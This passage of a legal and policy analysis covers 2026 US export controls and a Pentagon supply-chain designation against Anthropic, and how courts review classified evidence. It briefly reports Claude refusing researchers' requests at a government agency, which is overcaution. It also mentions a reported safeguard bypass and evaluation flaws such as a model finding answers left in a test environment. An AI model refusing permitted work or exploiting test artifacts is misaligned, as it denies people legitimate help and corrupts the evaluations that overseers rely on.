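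Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the letter rested on two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or any country in two further groups.

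Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out how far the order stretched these provisions. The Biden administration's export rule on AI had covered a model's weights, which someone could copy and take abroad. Lutnick's letter covered the model itself and access to it over the internet. Customers who use Fable 5 online send it questions and receive answers, but never get a copy. BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that this kind of remote use of software is not an export, and the opinions are still on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since legislators sometimes write bills to settle a doubt about existing law.

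The order's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about a short list of countries. It affected people with no obvious link to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian programmer at Legion. In Commerce's defence, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so a licence requirement for Russia alone might have done very little. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some public factual basis for the risk they identified, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

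Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. The letter also raises a free-speech question, since American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

### Why a court could do little about the evidence

Most American agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires them to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The Act also generally lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside. A judge can consider whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained its decision rationally.

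Export controls are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 4821(a) of title 50 (available on GovInfo), functions under this part of the export-control statute "shall not be subject to" the Act's main procedural sections or its chapter on judicial review (sections 701 to 706 of title 5). Commerce therefore did not have to invite comments before it wrote to Anthropic, and Anthropic could not use the ordinary route to argue in court that the decision was irrational. One of the two exceptions entitles a company to a hearing before Commerce fines it for breaking an order, but this does not help a company that complies.

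Courts can still consider whether an official exceeded the powers Congress granted or violated the Constitution, but such a case is harder to win. FedEx sued over how Commerce held it responsible for the contents of packages it carried, and lost in federal district court in Washington, D.C., in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020).

Legion took this route in the same court on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and asked the judge to cancel it. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A week later Commerce withdrew the order. Courts usually dismiss a case about an order that no longer exists, although the government's reserved right to reimpose the controls would give Legion an argument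 for continuing.

Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the same officials, and it was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

Even if Legion had won completely, the court might not have examined the evidence. A judge could hold that remote access is not an export, or that Commerce had the power it claimed, without asking whether the bypass was dangerous. Neither ruling would be much help to a developer who thinks the government got the facts wrong.

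### The missing parts of the procedure

It is unclear what evidence officials had when they issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessments were CAISI's job. In the exchanges S&P Global reports, he did not identify a test of the bypass or say when one was done. Only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the order. Officials had the results of the pre-launch tests, but those tests came before Amazon's discovery.

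Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter. BIS can therefore issue these letters quickly, but fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

Two House members from each party had already questioned whether this was lawful. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe section 4817 requires for emerging technologies. Kessler's answer about is-informed letters in general doesn't settle that point. The members also asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard, and whether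 Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

Anthropic had at most 90 minutes' notice and no written account of the government's concern. By its own account, it received only verbal evidence. It was better placed than many companies would be, because Amazon had already told it about the bypass and it soon reviewed a related report, though it had to infer that this report was the basis for the order. If suspicions about Chinese access also influenced the decision, Anthropic was answering only part of the case against it.

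Secrecy does not seem to explain the lack of a gist. The central document apparently came from Amazon, not from an intelligence agency, and Anthropic had probably read it. Officials could have identified the report and explained in a paragraph why its results were serious, without endangering any source. They could have left out any intelligence about China or described it in general terms.

The public got no official summary either. It learned about the letters mainly from journalists who saw copies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for business customers, advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, and to be ready to block or redirect those requests "until the scope of the directive becomes clearer".

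The order had no end date and was to last until BIS revised or cancelled it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online system, but the four House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant one or to lift the requirement. The letter did not require Commerce to review the restriction, which was short because the two sides reached a deal.

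Commerce has a more open way to act quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for new items in its regulations. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models. They and foreign governments might also learn from the published description what worries American officials, which would do real harm if the features are secret. That harm looks small for a bypass that Amazon had already reported to Anthropic.

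### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Lutnick's letter of 30 June relied on three commitments by Anthropic, listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. BIS had also reassessed the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

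Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is slightly awkward for Commerce, because the old safeguards were in place when it issued the order. But strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs fixing, and Anthropic's summary can't replace CAISI's own report.

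Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for government testing and research, and reports on cyber threats before it publishes them. These promises had little to do with the bypass. Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of existing work, and some may well be useful. But a company that has just lost its two best models is in a weak position to refuse, and the order's procedure did not limit officials to asking for a repair.

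Lutnick kept the power to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition would cover almost anything. The second would restrain him if the commitments were public and precise, but their specific terms remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal before the controls return. His earlier letter of 26 June was just as open-ended, letting him change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

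When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The word "approve" is surprising because the administration had just disclaimed any licensing of AI models. *The Fable Fiasco*, from R Street, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls the export-control order "the mandatory preclearance regime" that Executive Order 14409 had ruled out. This is a fair description of what happened to Fable 5, although the executive order did not change Commerce's export powers.

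### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch, at the government's request, on the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do. In a statement that Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Axios reported that OpenAI also called such government reviews unsustainable.

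The request did much less damage than the order. OpenAI's customers had to wait thirteen days for a new product, whereas Anthropic's lost one they were already using, on a Friday evening and without warning. OpenAI also had some influence over the terms. For a government with a preliminary finding and little time, asking a developer to start with a limited release is a sensible first step.

The request to OpenAI, though, involved even less formal procedure. Commerce's letter to Anthropic at least named an official, a legal basis and the models it covered, and Legion could challenge it in court. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge. No public document explains what officials had found, what would have satisfied them, or what they would have done if OpenAI had refused.

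Kessler came close to answering the last question at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. He said this after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, so his reply cannot show why the company agreed, but it does link the voluntary process to the export powers he runs.

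## Supply-chain exclusion and the designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth imposed a supply-chain designation on Anthropic that let the Pentagon keep the company's products out of military systems. By June, Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. The dispute arose because Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Hegseth did not claim that a test had found a dangerous capability in Claude. The case is still useful because two federal courts examined a national-security designation of an American AI developer and reached opposite results.

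### Three powers to shut out a supplier

A government that buys a router needs to know that nobody has hidden a back door in it. If its spies find one, telling the manufacturer could expose how they found it. Congress has therefore given officials three overlapping powers to exclude a supplier without showing it all the evidence.

The oldest of the three exclusion powers, section 3252 of title 10, covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding troops. Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it. The other two powers come from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Under section 4713 of title 41, the head of an agency can exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases of information technology. Under section 1323, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency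 body, recommends an order that can cover a group of agencies. The Homeland Security Secretary, the Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence can issue the order, which can also require agencies to remove products they already use.

The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* and the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* set these conditions:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Section 1323 |
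|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Same finding, after a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers | Council recommendation that summarises the risk and explains why less intrusive measures would not do |
| Notice before the decision | None | Notice with reasons, as far as security allows, and 30 days to reply | Same, plus (where practicable) steps that might change the Council's mind |
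| Urgent cases | No separate rule | Agency may act first, within 60 days of its finding, then must give notice and consider the reply | No exception |
| Congress | Notice with summaries of the risk and of the alternatives considered | Same; within 7 days of acting in urgent cases | Notice of the order |
| Later review | None required | Every year | At least every year |
| Court | No special route | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Same |

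Section 3252 gives a supplier the least protection. The Secretary can withhold his reasons if he finds in writing that disclosing them would be riskier than withholding them. If he withholds them, the law rules out review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a complaint about how an agency awarded a contract. A supplier would say that this wording rules out only bid protests, but the government could argue that it rules out all court review.

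Under section 1327 of the same title of the U.S. Code, every challenge to the use of the two FASCSA powers must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the official's powers or procedurally wrong, or that lacks substantial support in the record. The supplier receives the unclassified record, apart from privileged material. The judges read the classified part ex parte and in camera, and are not allowed to release it to the supplier. Section 1327 does not require the government to summarize it for the supplier.

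The laws also define the danger differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, whereas section 4713 concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Much of the Anthropic litigation depended on this difference in wording.

### How a contract dispute became a designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.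 It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

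Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X, said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and called the decision final.

The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter giving it 30 days to appeal, but the designation had already taken effect. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

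Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went well beyond the statutes, and the Justice Department later retreated from it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The original announcement had already led over a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with fears and questions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract to switch to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

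Hegseth had relied on both section 3252 and section 4713, which is part of FASCSA. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a FASCSA claim, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, so Anthropic had to challenge one decision in two cases.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August, four weeks after a hearing. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) is a live account of that hearing.

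By then the government had abandoned most of its technical case. Michael's memo had warned of backdoors and suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's statements to the press as a reason.

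Lin held that this was retaliation for protected speech. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a penalty, the government must prove that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had turned down the contract term quietly. But the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for two years without complaint, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

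Anthropic also won on the issue of notice. Lin ruled that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled the company to some kind of hearing before the designation took effect, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping one.

Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The law requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but neither the memo nor the letters to Congress discussed any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation to Hegseth cited an analysis from the chief information officer. The government conceded procedural errors, which Lin found were not harmless.

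She accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security and that the Pentagon can buy its AI from anyone it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

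The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

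At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This argument is strong for the Pentagon's own purchases but weaker for contractors, who might build Claude into the products they sell to the military.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Hegseth's determination had only to be reasonable, and the judges would resolve ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military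 operation would breach its terms. People could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Both courts seem to have considered the same episodes. In Lin's account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The evidence about military operations included an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, after which Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found none. The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth could reasonably worry that Claude would fail soldiers, and a problem that Anthropic had since fixed was still relevant to that question.

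The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model here as well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That would be true of any AI developer, but Anthropic differed from the others in having said it would not allow certain uses.

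The majority could uphold the designation without rejecting Lin's reading of section 3252, because it held that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive. Judge Henderson dissented on this point. The wording gives her some support, since "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. The practical argument for the majority's reading is that a software failure harms a commander just as much when the maker had good intentions.

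The two courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, which Lin had accepted on largely the same facts.

The industry association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Seventeen former national security officials objected more to the order of events, complaining that "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

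On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in the latest reports, from November. The section 4713 designation still stands, although Lin set aside the one under section 3252. Section 4713 requires a yearly review, so the Pentagon should re-examine its decision by about March 2027.

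### What this means for an order based on a secret test

These laws control what the government buys and what its contractors use for government work. An official who thought a model was too dangerous for the public could use these laws to remove it from Pentagon computers, but everyone else could keep using it. To stop a release, the government would need a different power, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June.

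A dangerous-capability finding also does not fit the definition of supply-chain risk well. Suppose the NSA's classified benchmark shows that a model can break into a power company's network. That is a reason to worry about the model's users, but it does not show that anyone might tamper with the government's own systems. A test showing that the model secretly inserts flaws into code would fit much better. Even then, the statute refers to manipulation by a "person", and the developer might not have known about the behaviour. The D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether a model's misbehaviour counts when nobody intended it.

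Neither case tested how judges would handle a classified benchmark. Lin could quote Michael's memo at length in a public order, and Anthropic's engineers could answer its claims about backdoors one by one. If the crucial evidence had been a classified score, the D.C. Circuit would have reviewed it without the engineers' input and asked only whether it was reasonable for Hegseth to rely on it.

Lin's judgment suggests that a court could still check the government's claims against its behaviour in a case about a secret test. She compared the two using mostly unclassified behaviour: the government threatened to compel supply, kept negotiating after the designation and discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Some similar comparisons would carry less weight in such a case, because an agency might sensibly want to keep a model that is good at hacking away from everyone else while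 using it for its own defence.

An agency that had tested a model and recorded the result before any public argument with the developer would also find it easier to prove that it would have acted regardless of what the developer said.

The law on advance notice is the least settled. Anthropic received its first formal notice after Hegseth had made his determination. Section 4713 permits notice that late only for an urgent national-security interest. The D.C. Circuit let the designation stand, and no other appeals court can hear a challenge under that section. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court changes the result, the Pentagon therefore has a favourable precedent for excluding a developer first and hearing its objections later. Lin's contrary ruling might persuade a judge considering an order under another law, but a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

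## Building an administrative record on secret evidence, and how a court reads it

Neither of the Anthropic supply-chain cases depended on a classified file, but American judges have much more experience with such files in terrorism cases. Since 1996 the Secretary of State has been able to put a foreign organisation on a public blacklist, partly on the basis of classified evidence that the organisation never sees. The procedure, in section 1189 of title 8 of the US Code, is a useful model because it covers every step from the first finding to an appeals court's decision.

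### How the State Department designates a terrorist organisation

The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality* (2021) requires the Secretary to find that the organisation is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that its terrorism threatens American nationals or national security. National security here includes the country's economic interests.

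A terrorist group that has stopped its attacks can still go on the list, but only if it has the "capability and intent" to resume them. An AI case would differ because a capability evaluation doesn't measure intent. Any intent would belong to a future user whom nobody has identified, so an official who restricts a model has to argue from what people in general might do with it.

The Secretary must create an administrative record and may rely on classified information in it. While that information stays classified, the government doesn't have to disclose it to anyone but a court. The record therefore has an open part and a classified annex.

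Seven days before publishing a designation, the Secretary sends congressional leaders and the relevant committees a classified notice with the findings and the facts behind them. The Treasury can then order American banks to freeze the group's assets, so it can't move its money out before the announcement. The designation takes effect when the Secretary publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The statute doesn't require the Secretary to publish the reasons for it. Members of the group can no longer enter the United States, and anyone who knowingly gives it material support faces prosecution, as the D.C. Circuit (2010) explained in a case about an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin.

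The organisation has 30 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, which later upheld one of the Anthropic designations. The judges base their decision only on the administrative record and any classified information the government submits ex parte and in camera. The designation stays in force while they consider the petition. A person on trial for supporting the organisation cannot argue that the designation was invalid.

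The People's Mojahedin and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers brought the first challenges to the statute, which Judge Randolph called unique. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit repeated the description from that first ruling, that the procedure lacks an adversarial hearing, evidence in the form courts are used to, and advance notice. Judges have since asked for more notice. The D.C. Circuit (2001) described its review as "quite limited". The organisation could not add to the file or comment on it, and never saw the classified part.

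Section 1189 has a minor rule that would suit AI models well. When a listed group changes its name, merges or re-forms under another name, the Secretary can amend the designation but must add the supporting information to the record. Developers constantly rename and update their models, so without a similar rule, an order against one version might come to cover its successors with no evidence about them in the record.

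### Sanctions and section 1702(c)

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring a national emergency, the President can use it to block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This power covers a Chinese AI developer much more easily than an American one.

Under section 1702(c) of title 50, if officials based a decision on classified information, the government may submit that information to a reviewing court ex parte and in camera, meaning that the judge reviews it privately, without the other side present. The subsection does not "confer or imply any right to judicial review", so a company on a sanctions list must find its right to sue elsewhere, usually in the Administrative Procedure Act.

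Section 1702(c) is much less detailed than section 1189. It only settles who may read the classified material once a case exists, and does not list findings, require a record or name a court. A 2019 law on North Korea sanctions contains a very similar provision. A new AI statute that copied only this clause would protect the government's secrets but would not help a developer challenge the decision.

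### What judges check and what they leave to the executive

Section 1189 lets the D.C. Circuit set aside a designation on five grounds (quoted in full in D.C. Circuit, 2004): the decision is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the Secretary's legal powers, lacking "substantial support", or contrary to the required procedure. Congress added the last two grounds in September 1996, five months after it passed the original law. It used almost the same list of five for the FASCSA exclusions.

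Support for a designation can be in the open record or the classified submission, so a designation could survive even if everything that justifies it is in the classified submission. The statute expressly allows the Secretary to consider classified material and show it only to a court, as the D.C. Circuit (2003) noted. *Blacklisting Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, a comment in a University of Pennsylvania law journal, identifies cases where the classified record is essential as the greatest test of the constitutional right to due process.

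"Substantial support" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. In the first People's Mojahedin case, in 1999, the judges asked whether the Secretary had enough in front of her to conclude that the groups were foreign and engaged in terrorism. They said they were not deciding whether the reports in the file were true. They refused to review her finding that the groups threatened national security, because they considered it a political judgement.

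Under this standard, a judge reviewing a restriction on an AI model could check whether officials tested the model they restricted, whether its score exceeded the threshold they had set, and whether the statute covers the danger they described. She would probably defer to officials on whether results from a simulated network predict what would happen to a real one, and on how much a foreign intelligence service would gain from the model.

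The mistakes most likely to matter fall between these two groups. A grader may have counted a failed attack as a success, or the model may have found the answer in a file that someone left in the test environment. A judge who would notice two witnesses disagreeing about the date of a bombing could easily miss a scoring error when the developer's engineers aren't there to point it out. Some countries partly address this problem with a special advocate, but section 1189 doesn't provide for one, so the file itself has to make such errors visible.

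### Xiaomi: two facts and a conclusion

On 14 January 2021, in the last week of President Trump's first term, the Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". Under an executive order based on IEEPA, Americans could no longer buy its shares, and those who already owned some had a year to sell. The Pentagon gave no explanation at the time. When Xiaomi sued, government lawyers produced the decision memo, which was two pages long.

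The memo relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The memo then concluded that Xiaomi met the legal criteria. Judge Rudolph Contreras provisionally blocked the restrictions on 12 March, three days before they were due to take effect.

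The memo misquoted the statute in a way that made the test easier to meet. The law covers a company owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with China's defence industry, but the memo's version covered any company that was itself affiliated with that industry. Contreras was willing to excuse this as a clerical slip, but not the memo's failure to explain how an award and an investment plan showed that Xiaomi was tied to the Chinese military.

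The two sides also disagreed about what "affiliated" meant. The government thought a common purpose or close association was enough. Contreras held that it required effective control or common ownership, and Xiaomi's founders and board control the company.

The facts looked even weaker in context. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chilli sauce and the head of an infant formula company. Xiaomi's competitors were also putting 5G and AI into their phones. If using those technologies made a company military, Contreras wrote, the label could apply to any Chinese firm whose technology had a military use, and perhaps to American firms with Chinese subsidiaries.

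The judge accepted that courts owe the government extra deference on national security, but a court can't defer to reasoning that an agency hasn't given. The government also conceded that it could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state. Meanwhile, Xiaomi's market value had fallen by about $10 billion.

The ruling was a preliminary injunction, so Contreras decided only that Xiaomi would probably win. It also doesn't show how a court would treat a weak unclassified memo with a strong classified annex, because the government said it did not plan to rely on any further evidence. An annex might have provided enough evidence for the government's factual claims, but it could not have changed the meaning of "affiliated".

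In an AI version of this memo, officials might write that the model scored 60% on a classified benchmark, that the developer has many foreign customers, and that the model therefore meets the criteria. The memo would lack an explanation of what an attacker can do with this model that he couldn't do before, and how the order would stop him.

### Kaspersky: a case built to be shown

Officials can instead try to build their case from material they can disclose. In September 2017 the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ordered federal agencies to find any software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and to begin removing it after 90 days. The notice from the Department of Homeland Security (2017) set out a procedure for affected companies to respond. Kaspersky had roughly two months to respond, and the department promised a final decision by mid-December.

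In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel recounts the reasons a senior official gave Congress: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence services compel the company's help and intercept its traffic, and antivirus software's broad access to any computer it protects makes it a very good way in for a spy.

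None of these points required proof that Kaspersky had spied on anyone. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) argued that Russia could exploit the software "with or without the company's cooperation". It also said Kaspersky had received the "complete unclassified rationale", which leaves open whether officials had classified reasons as well. Kaspersky Lab's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) objected that the directive rested on news reports instead of technical evidence.

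No court decided whether that objection was right. Congress passed its own, wider ban in November 2017, and a district court dismissed Kaspersky's challenge to the directive for lack of standing because overturning the directive alone would gain the company nothing. The court also rejected Kaspersky's claim that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld both rulings. The directive shows how to write a case using unclassified evidence, but no judge ruled on whether that evidence was sufficient.

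The Commerce Department later compiled a fuller record. It subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022, met with the company twice that year, and reviewed the documents Kaspersky handed over, along with public sources and unclassified information from other agencies, according to its *Final Determination* (2024). The resulting ban covers sales of Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products to Americans in general, without the exceptions in the 2017 directive, as a note to the Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01* explains. An AI agency could similarly request or subpoena a developer's own test results. Officials can discuss these freely with the developer because it has already seen them.

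The government's case against Kaspersky is easier to make in public than most AI cases would be, because the company's location, Russian law and the way antivirus software works are all public knowledge. By contrast, somebody has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a network. But officials can often run an unclassified test alongside the secret one, and if the unclassified result is alarming enough, they may not need to rely on the classified annex.

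### TikTok: a decision without the classified evidence

In January 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. No justice dissented. The government had filed classified evidence in the lower court, but the Supreme Court stated in a footnote to its main opinion that its holding rested on the public record.

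That record showed that TikTok collected extensive data about its 170 million American users, that Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to hand over data, and that China had spent years gathering information about Americans. TikTok didn't seriously dispute how much it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices replied that Congress could act on a reasonable inference about the future, and that courts owe Congress's predictions substantial deference.

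Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider the classified material. He thought secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" because people should normally have a chance to show that the case against them is untrue. He suggested that Congress, or the committee that works on court rules, might find a way to handle classified evidence that preserves that chance.

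Anyone drafting a record can also learn from how the Court handled the government's two reasons for the law, which were that China might collect Americans' data and that it might secretly manipulate what they watch. The manipulation concern raised harder free speech questions, which the Court avoided by finding that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone.

An agency with both open and secret evidence could state in its decision whether the open evidence would be sufficient by itself. If it would be, a judge may never need to open the classified annex. Otherwise, the judge at least knows that the decision depends on evidence only one side has seen.

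TikTok is weaker support for an agency than it may seem, because the Court was reviewing an Act of Congress. Congress does not have to compile an administrative record, but an agency subject to the Administrative Procedure Act must give the kind of reasons missing in Xiaomi. An agency also needs legal authority to act, however good its evidence is. When President Trump tried to restrict TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, federal courts blocked the restrictions because they went beyond that statute.

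### What a record on an AI evaluation should hold

No statute specifies what a file on a dangerous AI model must contain. The failures in these cases, and the ways AI tests go wrong, suggest that it should include at least the following.

| Item | What the file should hold | Where it can usually go |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, date and a digital fingerprint of the weights, or the developer's build number | Open part |
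| Safeguards | Whether filters were on, off or bypassed | Open part, with any working bypass in the annex |
| Test conditions | Prompts, tools, computing budget, human help, and whether anyone defended the target | Summary in the open part, secret tasks in the annex |
| Runs | Number of attempts, every result including failures, and the margin of error | Open part, unless the scores would reveal a secret threshold |
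| Comparison | Results of the same test on models people can already use | Open part for an unclassified test |
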